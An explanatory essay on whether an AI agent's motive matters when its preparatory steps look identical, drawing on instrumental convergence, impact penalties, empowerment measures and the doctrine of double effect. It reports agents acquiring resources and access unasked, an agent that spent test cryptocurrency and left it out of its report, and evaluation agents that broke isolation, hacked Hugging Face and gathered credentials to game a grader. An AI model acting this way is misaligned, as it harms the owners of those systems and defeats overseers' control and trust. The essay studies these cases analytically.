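# Whether an AI agent's motive matters when its preparatory actions are identical

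## Two agents, the same steps and different reasons

An AI agent is a software system, today usually a large language model connected to tools, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. Along the way it may take preparatory actions, which are steps that come before anyone needs or requests them and that make a later action possible or easier. For example, it might reserve computing capacity or renew access to a system. An agent can take the same step to serve its user or to gain control over its surroundings. Whether this difference in motive matters when the step is the same is a disputed question in ethics and criminal law as well as AI safety. One view is that overseers should judge the step by its effects. Another, which comes from the debate over the doctrine of double effect, is that an agent's aim can change what it is permitted to do. A third, more practical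 view is that motive matters mostly because it helps predict what the agent will do elsewhere.

Suppose a company asks an agent to move one of its services to a new data center by the end of the month. During the move, the agent also does three things that no one mentioned: it reserves spare computing capacity, renews a credential (a digital key to the company's systems) that is about to expire, and copies the backups. Two agents could take these steps for different reasons and leave identical logs. Agent A takes them because the move may need them. Traffic could jump halfway through, a lapsed credential would stall the job on the last night, and a second copy of the data would make a botched transfer recoverable. Agent B takes them because capacity and access help with whatever goals it later has, and the move gives it an opportunity to acquire them.

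AI agents already take unrequested steps of this general kind. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services He Never Asked For* (Smith, 2026) describes how Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for Amazon cloud services, and Posta was not sure what else it had touched. This is a single anecdote, and a muddled attempt to help would explain it. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports a case that is harder to interpret. A research agent at OpenAI spent test cryptocurrency without permission and then left the spending out of its report. The omission looks like concealment, but it could also be carelessness.

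### Why the steps look alike

The idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in 2008. Omohundro used "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced systems will show unless their designers explicitly counteract them, and included acquiring resources among them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a presentation of the paper, uses a chess-playing robot as its example. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, including chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors.

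The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the claim its best-known form in 2012 and called it instrumental convergence. He argued that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that this conflates the claim that something would be useful for an agent's goals with the claim that the agent will pursue it. The two differ because agents have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one of them. For example, money would help Thorstad with many projects, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it.

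If a step is useful to an agent, takes little effort and looks harmless, the agent is likely to take it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives something like a proof of this. The paper models an agent moving through a decision tree, where each option opens up a set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) from which the agent can go on to choose. The agent maximizes expected utility, but its utility function is drawn at random to represent an observer's ignorance of its goals. The draw favors no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences and gives zero probability to complete indifference.

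Tarsney then compares options by the power they confer:

- If the lotteries open to the agent after option X include all those open after option Y and some more besides, the random agent is more likely to choose X than Y.
- If X enlarges the set in every direction, so that everything Y offers lies strictly inside what X offers, the agent chooses X with probability 1.

The stronger result holds because X leaves some room in every direction around the best lottery that Y allows. X therefore also allows a nearly identical lottery that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, and any agent that prefers some outcome to another will prefer that lottery. Renewing a credential resembles the weaker case, since it keeps every existing option and adds some. Spare computing capacity is closer to the stronger case; Tarsney's own examples are money, energy and computing power.

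An overseer reading the logs can't infer an agent's motive from the reservation if both kinds of agent make it equally often. By Bayes's rule, the odds that an agent is like B after it makes the reservation equal the odds beforehand times the ratio of how often agents like B make such reservations to how often agents like A do. Suppose one agent in a hundred is like B, and both kinds reserve capacity 95 times out of 100. The ratio is 1, so the overseer should still put the chance that the agent is like B at one in a hundred.

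Tarsney concedes that the conditions are demanding. Few real steps are free, since reserved capacity costs money and may come out of another team's share. An option that rules out some choices while making others possible may also be impossible to rank by power. Predicting the choice then requires knowing the agent's goal. In these cases, A and B should also begin to act differently. A would pay for capacity only up to what it is worth to the move, and has no use for it on the first of next month. B might pay more and would rather keep it.

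"Power-seeking" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Thorstad points out that power in the formal sense only means being well placed to reach one's goals, and that seeking it is compatible with a selfless desire to benefit humanity. In that sense, agent A seeks power as much as B does. The sense that worries people about B is instrumental power-seeking, which means gaining resources, access or influence *because* they help with almost any goal. A gains them because they help with one job, so it is not seeking power in this second sense.

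Researchers who label agents' behavior run into the same difficulty. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, distinguishes power-seeking from self-preservation by an action's primary aim. It counts an attack as power-seeking if the agent already has secure resources, while an attack to get the minimum needed for survival counts as self-preservation. These examples rely more on the agent's circumstances than on its aim, presumably because circumstances can be observed. In the data-center case, the two agents' circumstances are also the same.

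### Motive, intention and side effect

An agent intends a result if it chooses a plan in order to bring that result about, either as the plan's end or as a means to that end. The philosopher Alison Hills contrasts intended results with those the agent merely expects. Someone who plans a shopping trip to get food intends to get food. They also expect the drive to wear down the tyres, but the wear is a foreseen side effect because it is no part of their reason for going.

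Both agents intend to hold the spare capacity. A holds it in order to finish the move, and foresees, without aiming at it, that for a few weeks it will control more machines than the task strictly required. B's goal is that extra control, and the smoother move is a side effect. But a foreseen side effect is not an accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a worker who keeps pumping water into a house's cistern after realizing that the water is poisoned. The worker has no wish to harm the inhabitants but still poisons them intentionally. If A knows that its reservation will leave another team's service without enough capacity, its position is a milder version of the worker's.

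The encyclopedia also distinguishes three forms of intention: doing something intentionally, the further intention *with which* one does it, and an intention for the future. A and B both reserve capacity intentionally, but with different further intentions. B may have no definite plan for the future, because "whatever it later wants" names no particular act. Neither agent has begun anything beyond the move. In the encyclopedia's baking comparison, shopping for the ingredients is preparation, and the baking starts only when the oven goes on, perhaps a week later. All three of the agents' steps are preparation in the same sense.

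"Motive" is the best word for B's case, since B may have no specific plan. In *Intention* (2nd ed., 1963), Anscombe treats motive as broader than intention. Revenge is a motive that refers to a past injury, while friendship presents an act in a certain light without naming a further goal. A plainer working definition for AI systems is that a motive is a simple factor, such as an aim or a concern, that explains an agent's behavior across many situations. Concern for the deadline would explain why A renews the credential, tests the new site early, and warns the company about a late delivery. This definition implies nothing about whether the agent has feelings. It differs from Anscombe's view that motives are not causes, because changing a factor that explains behavior in this sense should change the behavior.

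### Ascribing a motive to software

The definition rests on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can work from its physical makeup, assume it will behave as designed, as people do with alarm clocks, or treat it as a rational agent. The third method is the intentional stance. One works out what the thing ought to believe given its position, then what it ought to want, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett applies this method to people, animals, a chess computer that will not take a knight because doing so would lose a rook, and even a thermostat.

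The intentional stance is unnecessary for explaining a thermostat, but it is often the only practical method for a modern agent, because even the engineers who build language models often cannot follow their inner workings. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, grants that a calculator has no goals of its own but finds the stance increasingly useful for AI agents. Levine remarks that when an agent books the wrong flight, its operator asks what it was trying to do.

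Accounts differ on how much this commits anyone to. Dennett held that any system whose behavior the strategy predicts well is a believer in the fullest sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the stance as a pragmatic tool that assumes nothing about the system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) is closer to Dennett, arguing that if explaining a system requires ascribing agency to it, that is good evidence that it really is an agent. An overseer at the company can leave the question open, because all three positions allow the ascription where it predicts well.

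The practical objections are stronger. An observer can take a dog's drives for granted and infer its beliefs from its behavior. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two could explain the same action. In Levine's example, a delivery drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, but a pizza drone with a faulty map may leave its load on a highway. Similarly, a third agent with A's motive might misread the migration plan, believe the service needs ten times as many machines as it does, and reserve the spare capacity as a result. If the error were large enough, its reservation would be more alarming than B's.

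Some researchers doubt that there is a fact about why an agent acted. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measures show only how well a formal model fits a system. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes studies of AI "scheming" for using words like "willing" and "understand" where the findings do not support them. One of its examples is a study that used the term "evaluation awareness" for models' ability to tell, at better than chance, whether a transcript came from an evaluation.

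These are good reasons for care, and they suggest that anyone who ascribes a motive to an agent should be committed to predictions about situations not yet seen. Saying that the agent wants to finish the move implies that it will release the capacity when the move is done, while saying that it wants capacity implies that it will look for a reason to keep it. If two ascriptions predict the same thing in every case that anyone could construct, there is no point in choosing between them.

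### Three senses of "identical"

In the example so far, A and B take the same steps once. This is the weakest sense of "identical", because the agents could still act differently the next day. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026), in *Position*, describe two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. Someone who saw only the discount would miss the difference, but a recording of the meeting would reveal it. A recording of A and B at work would not reveal a difference, because both their conduct and its result are the same.

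A stronger claim is that the two agents behave the same in every tested situation. The company might run both through fifty simulated migrations and find no difference. This is better evidence, but it covers only the situations tested. Cherep and colleagues cite work on walking robots in which a very simple controller that ignores its sensors was competitive with learned controllers on the usual benchmarks. When the sensors were noisy, the learned controllers degraded sharply, while the simple one kept working. We can explain this without attributing motives to the controllers. They had performed similarly on the benchmarks for different reasons, and the difference became visible when conditions changed.

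The strongest claim is that the agents behave the same in every possible situation. That includes the situations people worry about, such as when nobody is watching, when the month is over and the capacity is still there, or when a mistake by the company leaves the agent in charge of far more than one service. The claim must also cover what each agent would do after the same further training, since a hidden difference could otherwise appear later. Expected harm depends on which situations arise and what the agent does in them. If A and B match in all of this, neither factor differs, so they cause the same harms with the same probabilities, every safeguard works equally well on both, and motive makes no difference to safety.

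Whether A and B would still have different motives is a separate question. Levine notes that the same behavior is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world, so more than one explanation can fit a perfectly matched pair. Under the working definition, these explanations would be rival descriptions of one pattern. Someone who thinks motives are inner facts could insist that B is still the worse agent, and might blame it more, but would have no reason to guard against it more closely.

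No finite set of tests can establish that two agents would act alike in every situation. Overseers have only one log or a batch of test results, and the dispute over motive is about those cases, where the agents have acted alike so far but may not continue to.

### Three questions about one step

People disagree partly because they are answering different questions. Some are asking whether the step was permissible, some are asking what the agent is like, and others are asking what its overseers should do next.

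A judgment of the act need not match a judgment of the agent. If the company forbids agents to reserve capacity without approval, A has broken a rule despite its good motives, though the lapse may show nothing worse than too much zeal. If company policy instead lets any agent reserve up to a fixed amount, and B stays under that limit, B has done nothing impermissible on a view that considers only rules and effects, but few companies would knowingly employ such an agent. Someone who thinks intention affects permissibility will judge B's reservation differently, but has to explain why two agents whose logged actions are identical are not equally permitted to take them.

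The overseers face a different question, which depends on what they can do and the drawbacks of doing it. They can cancel the reservation, put an expiry date on the credential and require approval for the next one. These measures work on both A and B, and the overseers can take them without judging motive. They may also have to decide whether to give the agent the next project, with wider access and less supervision. Finding nothing wrong with the reservation and seeing the move finish on time are not enough to settle that decision.

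## The case for judging the step by its effects

If agent A's reservation leaves another team short of computing capacity, the shortage is the same whether or not A meant well. This is the simplest reason to judge a preparatory action by its effects. A practical reason is that the company can measure capacity, money and access, but can only infer a motive.

The classic statement of the view is in chapter 2 of John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861), which holds that motive has much to do with the worth of the agent but nothing to do with the morality of the action. In Mill's view, saving a person from drowning is right whether the rescuer acts out of duty or hopes to be paid. He also says that someone who betrays a friend's trust commits a crime, even if they do it to help another friend to whom they owe more.

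### The tyrant's rescue

The clergyman J. Llewelyn Davies thought the drowning example proved the opposite, and Mill printed his objection in a footnote to the 1864 edition. Davies imagined a man who jumps into the sea to escape a tyrant, and a tyrant who pulls him out in order to torture him. He asked whether it would make anything clearer to call this rescue morally right. He also asked whether a utilitarian must say that a man who betrays a friend's trust, because keeping it would fatally injure the friend or someone close to the friend, commits a crime just as if he had acted from the meanest motive.

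In his footnote, Mill answers only the first case. He says the tyrant differs in more than motive from someone who rescues out of duty or benevolence. The act itself is different, because the rescue is the "necessary first step" of something far more atrocious than leaving the man to drown. Mill adds that no utilitarian would have disagreed if Davies had said that rightness depends on intention. By intention Mill means what the agent wills to do, and by motive the feeling that makes the agent will it. He holds that a motive that makes no difference to the act doesn't affect the act's morality, though it greatly affects our estimate of the agent, especially if it reveals a habitual disposition likely to lead to useful or hurtful actions.

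This reply applies to preparation because a preparatory action is a step toward something later. Mill is the best-known defender of separating acts from motives, but even he would want to know what the reservation was for. If agent B had reserved the capacity as the first stage of a plan to lock the company's staff out of their own systems, Mill would say that A and B had begun different acts, not that they had done the same thing for different reasons.

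B is harder to place than the tyrant, though, because it has no such plan. Its difference from A seems more like a difference in what Mill calls habitual disposition, which he says affects how we should regard the agent but not the morality of the act.

Another problem with Mill's reply is that it makes the nature of the tyrant's act, pulling his enemy from the water, depend on steps he has not yet taken. If the tyrant dies of a stroke on the way back to shore, his enemy goes home alive. A stricter effects theorist can avoid this problem by counting the rescue and the torture as two acts. On that view, a sailor who knew the plan should help haul the man aboard, provided there was a fair chance of freeing him afterward. Similarly, the company should let a useful reservation stand and block its harmful uses. The philosophers Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon have since defended a related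 separation between an act and the reasons behind it, and much of the law sets standards of conduct that apply regardless of motive.

### Measuring effects without asking why

Judging a step by its effects requires a way to score a step that has not yet helped or hurt anyone. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed one for a related problem in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Designers often give an agent a slightly wrong objective, and the agent can then do damage that later correction cannot undo, as when a factory robot breaks expensive equipment. They reasoned that a step with large effects on many unrelated goals probably also affects the goal the designers should have specified, so their method penalizes the agent for such effects.

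It does this by comparing the agent's position after an action with its position after doing nothing. The designers supply a set of other goals. For each goal *i*, Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at that goal if, in situation *s*, it took action *a* and from then on pursued the goal as well as possible. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty is:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

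Suppose the company chooses three other goals for the data-center agent and gets these (invented) values for reserving capacity:

| Other goal | After doing nothing | After reserving | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorb a traffic surge on another service | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Train a sales-forecasting model | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Keep this month's bill low | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | | 6 |

The penalty is 6. Because the units are arbitrary, the method divides the penalty by the total after the agent does nothing, which gives 0.3. The agent multiplies this by a weight, λ, and subtracts the result from its reward for the task. At λ = 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, the deduction for the reservation is about 0.2, so the reservation is worth making only if it adds more than that to the reward for the move.

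Agents A and B receive the same penalty if they have the same abilities, because each Q-value describes what the agent could achieve if it pursued a given goal, whether or not it ever does. A has no interest in forecasting sales, but the reservation would still make it better at doing so.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. This matters a great deal for preparation, because counting only losses would lower the reservation's score from 6 to 1 and leave the extra control unpenalized. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that hides from its operators to avoid being switched off loses no abilities but becomes much harder to correct. They tested the method in five small grid worlds, with the other goals drawn at random. It reached the best available outcome in all five, while a version that counted only losses disabled its off-switch.

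The penalty can be too small when an agent acts early. If the credential expires on Friday, an agent that does nothing on Monday can still renew it on Tuesday, so renewing it on Monday changes the agent's abilities very little and the penalty is close to zero. The same problem occurs in the off-switch example. At the discount rate in the experiments, the penalty for disabling the switch a step early is 1, but it would be 250 if the comparison were with an actual shutdown. The solution is to look further ahead, comparing renewing the credential and then waiting until Saturday with waiting all week. An agent that looked ahead in this way left the off-switch alone, while a simpler version disabled it.

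Another difficulty is that the penalty protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. Suppose the reservation uses up capacity that another team needs tonight. The agent could still give up the reservation, so its own Q-values may show no loss, even though the team cannot run its job. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from people's options and measures human power as the capability to attain a wide variety of goals. Such a measure would count the team's loss directly.

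The 2019 method also relies on the agent to subtract the penalty from its own reward, which an agent like B would have no reason to do. Turner extended the work in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty so that weaker overseers can restrain a stronger language-model agent from outside.

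Another approach estimates an agent's influence from records of its behavior. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) measures empowerment, which is roughly how much an observer can learn about later events from an agent's actions. If the same things would happen whatever the agent did, its empowerment is zero. The estimate uses what the agent saw, what it did and what it saw later, but not its goals. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a website and log in before it could start work. It succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.27 bits on average, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones (estimates can fall slightly below zero).

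Logging in therefore counts as a gain in influence, whatever the login is for. But empowerment can be a misleading measure. One model scored high on a set of tasks partly because it strayed to real websites outside the test in 40 percent of its runs. Empowerment also misses indirect influence, such as changing what other agents believe.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best practical evidence for the effects view comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security weaknesses. It had reduced their usual safeguards for the test, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions. Over several days they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,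 reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the nonprofit carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, but it still had to rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials, bring in outside forensic specialists and advise users to replace their access tokens. It did all this before it knew which model was behind the intrusion or why the agents had done it.

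The agents' reasons were ordinary. *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation* (OpenAI, 2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. A month later, the fuller account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) listed among the primary causes that agents tried to look up the answers and that they rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents kept going after they had found their answers because they believed the grader would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

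METR had AI models read the written reasoning of 100 agents and classify their stated reasons for joining the attack during its busiest hour. The models labeled 97 agents as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, and 66 as showing a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary with the same title that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

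Most of these agents were not much like A or B, because they wanted a passing score, and some did serious damage to get it. A safeguard designed to detect only agents bent on gaining control could easily have missed them. Sorting them by motive would also have been difficult. OpenAI found that some agents stopped their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group, which is close to B's reason for reserving capacity. Levine adds that hundreds of them got the goal of hacking the site from another agent. Hugging Face had to repair the same damage whatever the agents' motives were.

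### Actual and expected effects

In the weeks before the break-in, however, the visible effects looked manageable. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on June 27 to suspicious activity involving a message board, and the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board, though the people in charge did not yet understand the board's significance. The evaluations resumed with the visible damage repaired, but the agents were still trying to do the same things, and by July 8 they had a new board.

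Judging a preparatory action by its results runs into the same problem. When the agent reserves capacity, the only immediate result may be a charge on a bill. Whether anything worse follows depends largely on what the agent does next.

Defenders of the effects view can reply that overseers should judge a step by its expected effects, which weight each possible result by its probability, rather than by its actual ones. Jeremy Bentham reasoned this way in *Of the Consequences of a Mischievous Act*, a chapter of his 1789 book on morals and legislation. He held that an act is harmful if its certain *or probable* consequences are harmful, and that part of the danger it creates comes from the same person's future behavior. He gives the example of a man who gets drunk once and comes to no harm. The act still has a harmful tendency, because enough such evenings would injure him and each one makes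 him more inclined to repeat it.

Judging a step by its expected effects also handles luck better than judging it by its actual effects. Suppose someone cancels B's reservation before B can use it, while A's reservation happens to leave another team short of capacity during an outage. A's step then had worse actual effects than B's, but nobody could have known that when deciding whether to approve it.

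Invented figures can illustrate the reply. Suppose the reservation costs $2,000 and has a one in ten chance of preventing a $50,000 outage. Leaving misuse aside, it is worth $3,000 to the company. Suppose also that an agent that kept the capacity and misused it would cause a $1 million loss, and that the chance of this is 1 in 10,000 for A and 1 in 50 for B. The expected loss from misuse is then $100 with A and $20,000 with B, so the reservation is worth $2,900 if A makes it and has an expected net cost of $17,000 if B does.

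An overseer who cannot tell the agents apart has to judge the step by its average effect across them. If one agent in a hundred is like B, the expected loss from misuse is $299 and the reservation is still worth making. It is no longer worth making if the chance that the agent is like B exceeds about 15 percent. Evidence about motive can therefore change whether a step is worth taking, even when the step itself is the same.

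Bentham accepted this consequence. *Of the Consequences of a Mischievous Act* lists motive, disposition, intention and awareness of the circumstances among the things on which an act's further danger depends. According to an earlier chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*, a person's disposition itself depends on the motives that are apt to influence them. Bentham also distinguished danger, which depends on the agent's real state of mind, from alarm, the fear that an act spreads, which depends on the agent's apparent state of mind. Two agents with identical logs would cause the same alarm, but B would be more dangerous.

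Turner's penalty can take the same kind of evidence into account. The sum of changes in ability is the same for A and B, but someone has to choose λ, which Turner and colleagues suggest interpreting as the designer's doubt about whether the agent has the right objective. A company that became suspicious of its agent could raise λ from 0.67 to 2, which would increase the penalty for the same reservation from 0.2 to 0.6.

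The Hugging Face incident suggests that evidence about an agent's reasons can arrive in time to be useful. OpenAI had not been running its monitors of models' written reasoning on these evaluations. It later found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Its system for reviewing agents' actions would also have flagged many of the dangerous steps, so the written reasoning was not the only possible source of warning.

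Limits on what an agent can do with reserved capacity make motive less important. If the reservation expires automatically and the worst possible misuse costs $50,000, the expected loss with B falls to $1,000. The company should then allow the reservation even if it is certain the agent is like B.

On this view, motive matters only insofar as it changes the probabilities of different outcomes. If the well-meaning agent that misread the migration plan also had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a million-dollar loss, its reservation would have the same expected cost as B's. Someone who judges by expected effects must therefore treat the two reservations alike, even though one agent is making a mistake and the other is trying to gain control.

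## Double effect: control as an aim and control as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect is the best-known attempt to justify treating two agents differently when their actions have the same expected effects. According to the doctrine, it is sometimes permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end.

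### From self-defense to four conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas's 13th-century discussion of self-defense. Augustine had argued that private people may not kill even to save themselves. Aquinas answered that one act can have two effects, of which the agent intends only one. Someone who fights off an attacker may intend to save their own life, while the attacker's death is "beside the intention". Aquinas added that a defender who uses more violence than necessary acts wrongly, however good the intention.

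Later Catholic writers turned this into a list of conditions. In the version that Joseph Mangan published in 1949, an agent who foresees both a good and a bad effect may act only if:

1. the act is good in itself, or at least morally neutral;
2. the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
3. the bad effect is not the means of producing the good one;
4. there is a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

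The standard illustration compares two bombers. A tactical bomber destroys a munitions depot, knowing that the explosion will also kill children in a nearby school. A terror bomber bombs the same depot to kill the children and demoralize the enemy. *The Double Failure of ‘Double Effect’*, a critical essay, describes the two cases as "behaviourally identical". If the depot is important enough, the tactical bomber meets all four conditions. The terror bomber intends the deaths as a means, so the terror bombing is impermissible even if it kills no more people than the tactical bombing.

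In the Catholic tradition, the ban on intentionally killing the innocent is absolute. Secular versions are usually weaker, requiring only a stronger justification for an intended harm than for the same harm as a side effect. The weaker version fits cases about computing capacity better, since few people would think that an agent must never deliberately inconvenience its employer. Neither version permits a harm merely because it is a side effect. In the encyclopedia's example, a doctor may not give a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stone pain, even if the doctor wants only to relieve the pain.

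### The conditions applied to agents A and B

Applying the conditions to the data-center case requires specifying the harm. Suppose that the company's staff must cancel the reservation before moving the machines to other work, and that canceling it takes a day. The harm is then that the company has a little less control over its own equipment.

Whether reserving machines is a neutral act or a breach of company rules does not depend on which agent does it. The reasons for allowing the harm are also equally strong, because the reservation protects the move against an outage equally well in both cases. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, argues that judging proportionality means checking whether accepting the side effect would violate some other moral norm, such as fairness, rather than adding up benefits. Under this test, one would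 ask whether the reservation would still seem acceptable if the agent's own project were the one waiting a day for machines, and the answer is again the same for A and B.

Any difference must therefore lie in what the agents intend, which is harder to identify during preparation than in the bombers' case. The terror bomber's means is killing children and the tactical bomber's is destroying a depot, but A and B share the same means, holding the machines. They can still differ in whether they aim at the loss of human control that comes with the reservation. A foresees the day's delay but has no use for it. B wants the machines for purposes the staff may not approve of. If the staff could take the machines back at once, they would do so as soon as B put them to some other use. B is therefore relying on the delay, so its reservation fails the conditions on intention and means.

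This result concerns only one harm. If the reservation also leaves another team short of capacity, neither agent needs the shortage or gains from it. The shortage is a side effect for both, so the doctrine gives no reason to distinguish between them over it.

### A test of what an agent intends

So far, this report has assumed what B's plan is. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal way to work out what an agent intends. Under its definition, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided that action were also guaranteed to produce the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway, but he would still want to start it if the car were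 going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intends the payment but not the damage to the car.

Some actions have several reasons, none of which would be enough by itself. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. The full definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes, Y, that satisfies:

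E[U | *a*] ≤ E[U | *a′*, with Y fixed as *a* would have made it]

Here *a* is what the agent did, *a′* is something else it could have done, and E[U] is its expected utility. The set must also be minimal, meaning the inequality fails if any outcome is left out. (The paper also specifies the circumstances in which each outcome is fixed, which makes no difference here.) The charity also signs Alice up for its newsletter, but she does not intend this, because the inequality holds without it.

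The table below applies the test to the two agents, using invented values. A's values are in thousands of dollars and use the earlier figures, where −2 is the price of the reservation and −5 is the expected loss from an outage without it. B's values are in arbitrary units, and B gets nothing from machines that the staff can take back at once.

| Situation | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
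| The agent reserves the machines | −2 | 10 |
| The agent does nothing | −5 | 0 |
| It does nothing but gets the machines anyway, and staff can take them back at once | 0 | 0 |
| It does nothing and gets no machines, but staff would need a day to take any back | −5 | 0 |
| It does nothing but gets the machines anyway, and staff need a day to take them back | 0 | 10 |

If A is sure to get the machines anyway, doing nothing is better for it than reserving them, so A intends to hold the machines. The delay is a side effect for A, because a guaranteed delay without the machines leaves A at −5, and adding the delay to the machines gains it nothing. B intends both, because neither the machines nor the delay is worth anything to it on its own, but together they are worth as much as the reservation.

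An agent can intend to weaken human control without wanting control for its own sake. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that has to fetch coffee and will fail if anyone switches it off on the way. If it resists being switched off so that it can fetch the coffee, it intends to resist, even though coffee is all it wants. Similarly, suppose A expects another team to claim the machines halfway through the move, and chooses this kind of reservation because the delay would stop them. A would then intend the loss of control as a means of helping its user. Under the doctrine, its reservation would now need the stronger justification that B's does.

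The test also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues use a well-known example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to kill him in this way. Likewise, the agent that misread the migration plan intended only to provide the capacity the migration seemed to need. The doctrine therefore distinguishes this agent from B, even if the two cause the same expected loss.

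Overseers cannot look up an agent's utilities, so the paper also gives a behavioral version of the test, in which an observer secures the outcome in advance and watches whether the agent still acts the same way. The company could set aside spare machines for the move, keep them under the staff's control, and tell the agent. A would then have no reason to make its own reservation, while B still would. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the agent chooses optimally however its situation changes and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so.

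Language models fit that description only roughly. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether someone with a suspected heart attack should chew aspirin, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, it recommended the aspirin. By the behavioral test, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical attention, which seems right. In a second case, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused once the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. It is more plausible that the extra sentence made GPT-4 recognize what the text was, or changed how it balanced being helpful against avoiding harm. The data-center test could mislead in a similar way. If the company announces that it has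 set machines aside, B may infer that someone is watching its reservations.

An agent's statement of its intention does not settle what it intends. In a passage that appears in First Things' *The Use and Abuse of Double Effect*, Anscombe ridiculed the idea that you can make any action lawful by "making a little speech to yourself" about what you mean to do. The delay is still part of B's plan even if B writes in its log that it is reserving capacity only for the migration.

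### What an agent that regrets the harm will do

Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that the doctrine should also require an agent to keep a harmful side effect small, which Mangan's conditions do not. He held that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to run extra risks themselves, or give up part of the benefit, to reduce it. This requirement fits the rest of the doctrine, because someone who truly regrets a harm will try to cause less of it.

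It also implies that the two bombers will usually behave differently. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that they differ little in their hostility to the civilians, since each will maneuver toward the civilians' deaths for as long as there is reason to. Moschella replies that the tactical bomber maneuvers toward the depot. The tactical bomber will attack at another hour if fewer civilians will be nearby then, and will use a more accurate bomb if one is available, while the terror bomber has no reason to do either.

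The two agents would again choose differently if they could pay $2,300 instead of $2,000 to reserve machines that the staff can take back within a minute. An agent that serves the move and regrets the loss of control would choose these machines. The reservation would still be worth making, although its expected net benefit to the company would fall from $3,000 to $2,700. B has no use for such machines, because the staff could take them back before it had used them for its own ends. B might choose them anyway to avoid suspicion, but it would then give up the control it wanted.

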